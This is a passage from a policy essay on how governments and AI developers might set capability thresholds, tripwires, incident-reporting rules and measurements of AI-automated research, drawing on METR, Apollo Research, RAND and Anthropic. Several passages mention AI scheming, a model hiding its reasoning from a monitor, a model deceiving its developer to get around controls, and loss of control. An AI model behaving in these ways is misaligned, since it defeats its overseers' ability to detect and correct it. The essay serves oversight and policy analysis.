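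However, an official may not be able to publish the reasons for granting an exception. If the evidence were as sensitive as that in METR's assessment of Anthropic, the official could publish only a conclusion, which outsiders would have to trust. An independent body could read the full reasons in private, and an expiry date would stop an exception from becoming permanent.

### Graded steps

A single threshold gives little warning and requires the whole response at once. In *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, suggests dividing the path to a dangerous capability into smaller skills that a model must have first. Its example is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer would reject.

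Developers would tell government institutes such as AISI about each precursory skill as soon as they found it, before releasing the model. The institutes would alert one another, and would handle the information more securely the closer the skill was to the final "red line". Companies could also attach a safeguard to each precursory skill, so that their response was proportionate to the evidence.

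If a danger D requires every one of the skills c₁ to cₙ, then

$$P(D) \le \min_i P(c_i)$$

If a danger requires a model to hide its reasoning from a monitor, and evaluators put the chance that the model can do this at 5%, the chance of the danger is at most 5%, however well the model does on other tests. Finding that the model has this skill proves much less, because it may lack another skill the danger requires.

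This works only if the skills are necessary. A model that can't do one step itself may get a person or another program to do it. More steps also mean more definitions to dispute, and a new model may pass several at once, which would remove most of the extra warning. Apollo Research wants standards bodies to settle the list eventually, but suggests that the Frontier Model Forum lead the early work. The forum's members are the companies the steps would restrict, so they would have some interest in setting the steps high.

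### Cheap tests before expensive ones

METR's sample policy, meant for developers whose models are still well behind the leaders, deals with the burden of false alarms by splitting testing into two stages. In the first, developers run only inexpensive benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, plus questions on laboratory methods and tests of finding software vulnerabilities. METR leaves the pass marks blank but recommends setting those for dangerous subjects well below expert level, which is 79% on one set of laboratory questions.

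Closer testing begins if a model reaches any of these marks, or if the developer has specially trained it on chemical or biological data. Nobody has to show that the model is dangerous at this point, and a false alarm leads to unnecessary testing but doesn't stop a launch.

In the second stage, evaluators try hard to get the model's best performance and look for tasks that it still can't do but that a model with the dangerous capability could. If the evidence shows the capability or leaves it uncertain, the developer must add the required safeguards or halt development and deployment until it has them.

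The two stages together produce fewer false alarms than the cheap tests alone but can miss more dangerous models. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the cheap tests flag 90% of dangerous models and 15% of harmless ones. Closer testing then confirms 95% of the flagged dangerous models and clears two thirds of the flagged harmless ones.

| Cheap tests | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models restricted |
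|---|---|---|
| Flag 90% of dangerous and 15% of harmless models | 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 86% | 0.15 × 1/3 = 5% |
| Set lower, to flag 99% and 40% | 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 94% | 0.40 × 1/3 ≈ 13% |

The lower thresholds catch more dangerous models because closer testing can correct mistakes only about the models sent to it. They also send many more harmless models to this expensive stage.

This design is of little use for the leading companies, whose models all pass the inexpensive tests. METR warns that its second-stage measures may be inadequate for them. For cyber capability, the developer need only study the possible damage and consider restrictions under the sample policy, which is closer to a reassessment trigger than a tripwire.

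### The share of AI research done by AI

RAND's trigger for reassessment, that more than half of AI research is "substantially automated", can be compared with an actual measurement. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the two levels relevant to this comparison. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

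In August, Claude led 26% of the measured work, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90%, and none of the work was fully autonomous.

RAND's trigger refers to AI research in general, whereas Anthropic's index covers one company. Sarma and colleagues also don't say whether "substantially automated" means that AI leads the work or only does large parts of it. Depending on which they mean, Anthropic was either far below or far above 50% in August.

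Anthropic's own models also made the ratings. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records, including internal messages, and grouped them under 542 headings. Claude researched how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. The two models are related, so they may make the same mistakes, and the ratings could be too high or too low.

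Outside evaluators could check this with fairly little work. If they rated 400 randomly chosen tasks and found that Claude led 26% of them, the sampling error would be about four percentage points in either direction. They would need access to confidential records, which Anthropic says it will give to evaluators from several organisations.

To compare the designs, suppose that crossing 50% triggers the requirements that METR's sample policy attaches to automated AI research. Under these requirements, before using the model internally, the developer must protect it from theft by the most capable states, publish a plan for alignment methods to keep pace with capabilities, and argue in a safety case that the model won't cause unacceptable outcomes such as sabotaging safety research.

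| What counts as automated | Latest figure by August | Tripwire at 50% | Default with override at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude works without people | 0% | No action | No action |
| Claude leads | 26% | No action | No action |
| Claude writes the code | About 80% | Stop internal use until the requirements are met | The same, unless an official publishes reasons for continuing |
| Claude at least collaborates | Over 90% | Stop internal use until the requirements are met | The same, unless an official publishes reasons for continuing |

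The figure for code comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Writing code is only one part of research, but it is easy to count, so a regulator might well have chosen it.

Under either of the looser definitions, the tripwire would have stopped Anthropic's internal use of Claude for an unknown period, because the company thinks that level of security is currently impossible without government help. With a default, an official could have kept Claude in use by explaining that people still supervised all the work, and perhaps by setting a date to decide again. Under the stricter definitions, neither design would have required anything, and RAND's own trigger would not have led to a review.

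A tracking entry would have depended less on the definition and would not have required anyone to act. In August it would have recorded all four figures, the February reading, the fact that Claude made the index ratings, the date of the next reading, and the question of whether AI is speeding up its own development.

The two readings can help officials decide when to look again. The share that Claude leads rose from 1% in February to 26% in August. It would reach 50% around February 2027 if it rose in a straight line, or around October 2026 if it followed an S-shaped curve, as the spread of new methods often does. Two readings can't show which is right, but if it is the S-shaped curve, officials who met every six months might not see that the share had passed 50% until four months later.

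### Share and speed

Mint reports that Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly. The best later evidence is about the pace of progress rather than the share of work. In November, AP (2026) reported that METR had found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. thezvi gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and notes that METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

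Share and speed need not move together. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, says that if AI does a share s of the work k times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

If Claude had done its 26% instantly, the factor would have been only 1/0.74, or about 1.35. The actual effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people become the bottleneck. The Next Web reports that human review of code now limits Anthropic's pace.

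A tripwire at 50% of research "led" by AI could therefore go off too late. If METR's central estimate is right, progress had already doubled by October, when the latest published share was about half of RAND's threshold. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR had objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

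Reading several indicators together would be safer than relying on one. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how far AI has automated AI research and how that affects progress and human oversight. One proposed measure is capital's share of research spending, which should rise if companies replace staff with computing power. On oversight, Mint reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time in August. Anthropic's monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of them.

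Outsiders can't collect most of the indicator data themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds that public knowledge depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. A law could improve on that by requiring companies to report measurements regularly, without attaching any response to the results.

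### What current law fixes

Anthropic lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the EU AI Act with its code of practice as the laws that require published safety frameworks. Such a requirement mainly gives outsiders, and possibly a regulator, a text to hold the developer to. It doesn't by itself set a capability threshold or a response.

Legislators have set some thresholds themselves, such as the EU AI Act's threshold for training computation, but they have not set thresholds for capability. The EU code requires signatory companies to identify, assess and reduce risks, and according to Gomez and colleagues it specifies four risk areas: weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

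Incident-reporting rules come closest to tripwires, because a defined event requires a report. But Gomez and colleagues found that most of these rules apply only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A developer can see the theft but may never learn what the thieves did with the model. Gomez and colleagues identify one exception, which requires a developer to report a model that deceives it to get around controls, even if no harm has occurred.

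SB 53 also sets very high thresholds, such as more than 50 people killed or badly hurt, or damage to property above $1 billion. Such figures are easy to apply but miss smaller disasters. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader but harder to apply, because it includes breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. A developer would first have to work out what every relevant duty requires, and then which data would reveal a breach.

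The EU's rules for computer failures at financial firms suggest a compromise. They combine several modest, measurable thresholds, including effects on more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, a failure lasting more than 24 hours, and losses above €100,000. Firms must also add together incidents with the same cause. Regulators could set similar thresholds for AI incidents, though they would have less experience to guide their choice of numbers.

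### Incidents that cross borders

A government may need help from other countries before it knows how serious an incident is. Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding when to ask for that help. Gomez and Machado explain the criteria in plainer terms in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*

Officials first ask whether AI helped cause the incident and whether another regime, such as one for military matters, already covers it. They escalate at once if a model has helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone has taken model weights, or if the developer has lost control. For other incidents, they check for a pattern of related events, then the type and severity of harm, whether containment needs several countries, and whether irreversible damage would spread. They consider near misses last. They then decide whether to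 escalate, alert other countries, or take no international action.

One design combines a tripwire for a few urgent events with graded judgement for the rest. Gomez and colleagues tried it on ten incidents and variations of them. Five incidents led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, but less well for harm that builds up. For example, xAI's chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak of one episode. Officials would have to consider the images together to see how severe the harm was.

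Some harms, such as psychological harm from chatbots, never stop, so a trigger based on the presence of harm would always be on. Gomez and colleagues suggest following the example of banks, which expect some fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. The trigger would be an abnormal change in the rate, severity or spread of the harm. This design suits the slow risks that Karnofsky thought were a poor fit for if-then commitments, but somebody has to decide how much harm is normal.

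The proposal leaves governments to decide what the international response should be. It also depends on data held by companies, intelligence services and journalists, none of whom has complete information.

### If the choice disappears while governments watch

Incident rules help only if governments can still act once they know about the danger. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that governments may lose that ability while they wait for better evidence. Barnett considers a future in which major governments decide to restrain AI development by banning training above a set amount of computing power, gathering AI chips into monitored data centres, restricting some research and verifying one another's compliance.

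He identifies 15 developments that could make this much harder. He considers four reversible, six difficult to reverse and five almost impossible to reverse.

| Type of development | Example | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over hardware | Untracked chips spread too widely to find | Difficult |
| Weaker limits on training | Better algorithms let developers train dangerous models with fewer chips | Almost impossible |
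| Dangerous models | A developer trains one, and nobody can prove that every copy is gone | Almost impossible |
| Political obstacles | The economy comes to depend on advanced AI | Difficult |

Better algorithms show how quickly the position could change. Estimates that Barnett cites put the yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given capability at anywhere from 3 to 60 times. If that factor is g, the number of chips needed falls from 10,000 to 10 in

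$$\frac{\log 1000}{\log g} \text{ years}$$

assuming the same chips and training time. That is about 6.3 years at the slow rate and 1.7 at the fast one. A government could monitor a data centre of 10,000 chips, but it would struggle to find every group of ten.

This is a serious problem for tracking, because waiting has option value only if it is still possible to act later, and it is also a problem for tripwires. Barnett argues that there are no clear points of no return, and concedes that weak tests make it hard to set red lines around capabilities. He therefore recommends acting before any threshold is reached, by tracking chips, keeping their manufacture concentrated, developing ways to monitor them, requiring companies to report capabilities and incidents, and beginning talks between the US and China.

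Barnett thinks these measures would cost relatively little now. That is plausible for reporting and diplomacy, but less so for limiting direct chip sales to small buyers or requiring chips to prove their location before they work. Buyers would bear those costs even if no government wanted to restrain AI. If nobody can identify the point of no return, nobody can use evidence to show that acting early was unnecessary, so the argument could justify precautions indefinitely. Barnett says the measures matter less to governments that would accept a lower level of assurance.

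Even so, governments could apply his main point without accepting his whole programme. They could track their own ability to act as well as what AI can do. For example, a rise in the number of untracked chips could require officials to review their plans by a set date, even if nobody knew exactly how many would be too many.

### Rules built on poor measures

The usual objection to acting early is that governments will write today's poor measures of AI capability into law. Sarma and colleagues note that models often reach the ceiling of leading benchmarks within two years, which leaves a legislature little time to pass a law and then correct it.

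A measure that OpenAI proposed in November 2026 illustrates the danger. *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues for comparing models by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. By OpenAI's figures, log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and has since gone below 0.8. The company hopes the measure will inform shared safety standards, but says nobody could have known beforehand which capabilities would appear at which values.

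Suppose a government had adopted perplexity as its measure in 2023 and required new safeguards once a model scored clearly better than GPT-4. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after the stage that perplexity measures. The rule would have required no new safeguards while models learned to reason through long problems. Scores also depend on the test data and on how a model divides text into pieces, so regulators would find it hard to compare companies.

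Legislators can reduce this risk by writing the purpose into the law and letting a regulator choose the measure. METR's sample policy does something similar within a company by requiring a committee to approve any change at least two weeks before it takes effect. A developer with the power to replace a bad test could also use it to replace an inconvenient one, so someone else should hold that power.

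The objection is strongest against a rule that stops a product when a measure reaches a fixed number. It is much weaker against a requirement to report several measures or hold a review, because the reviewers can recommend a better measure.
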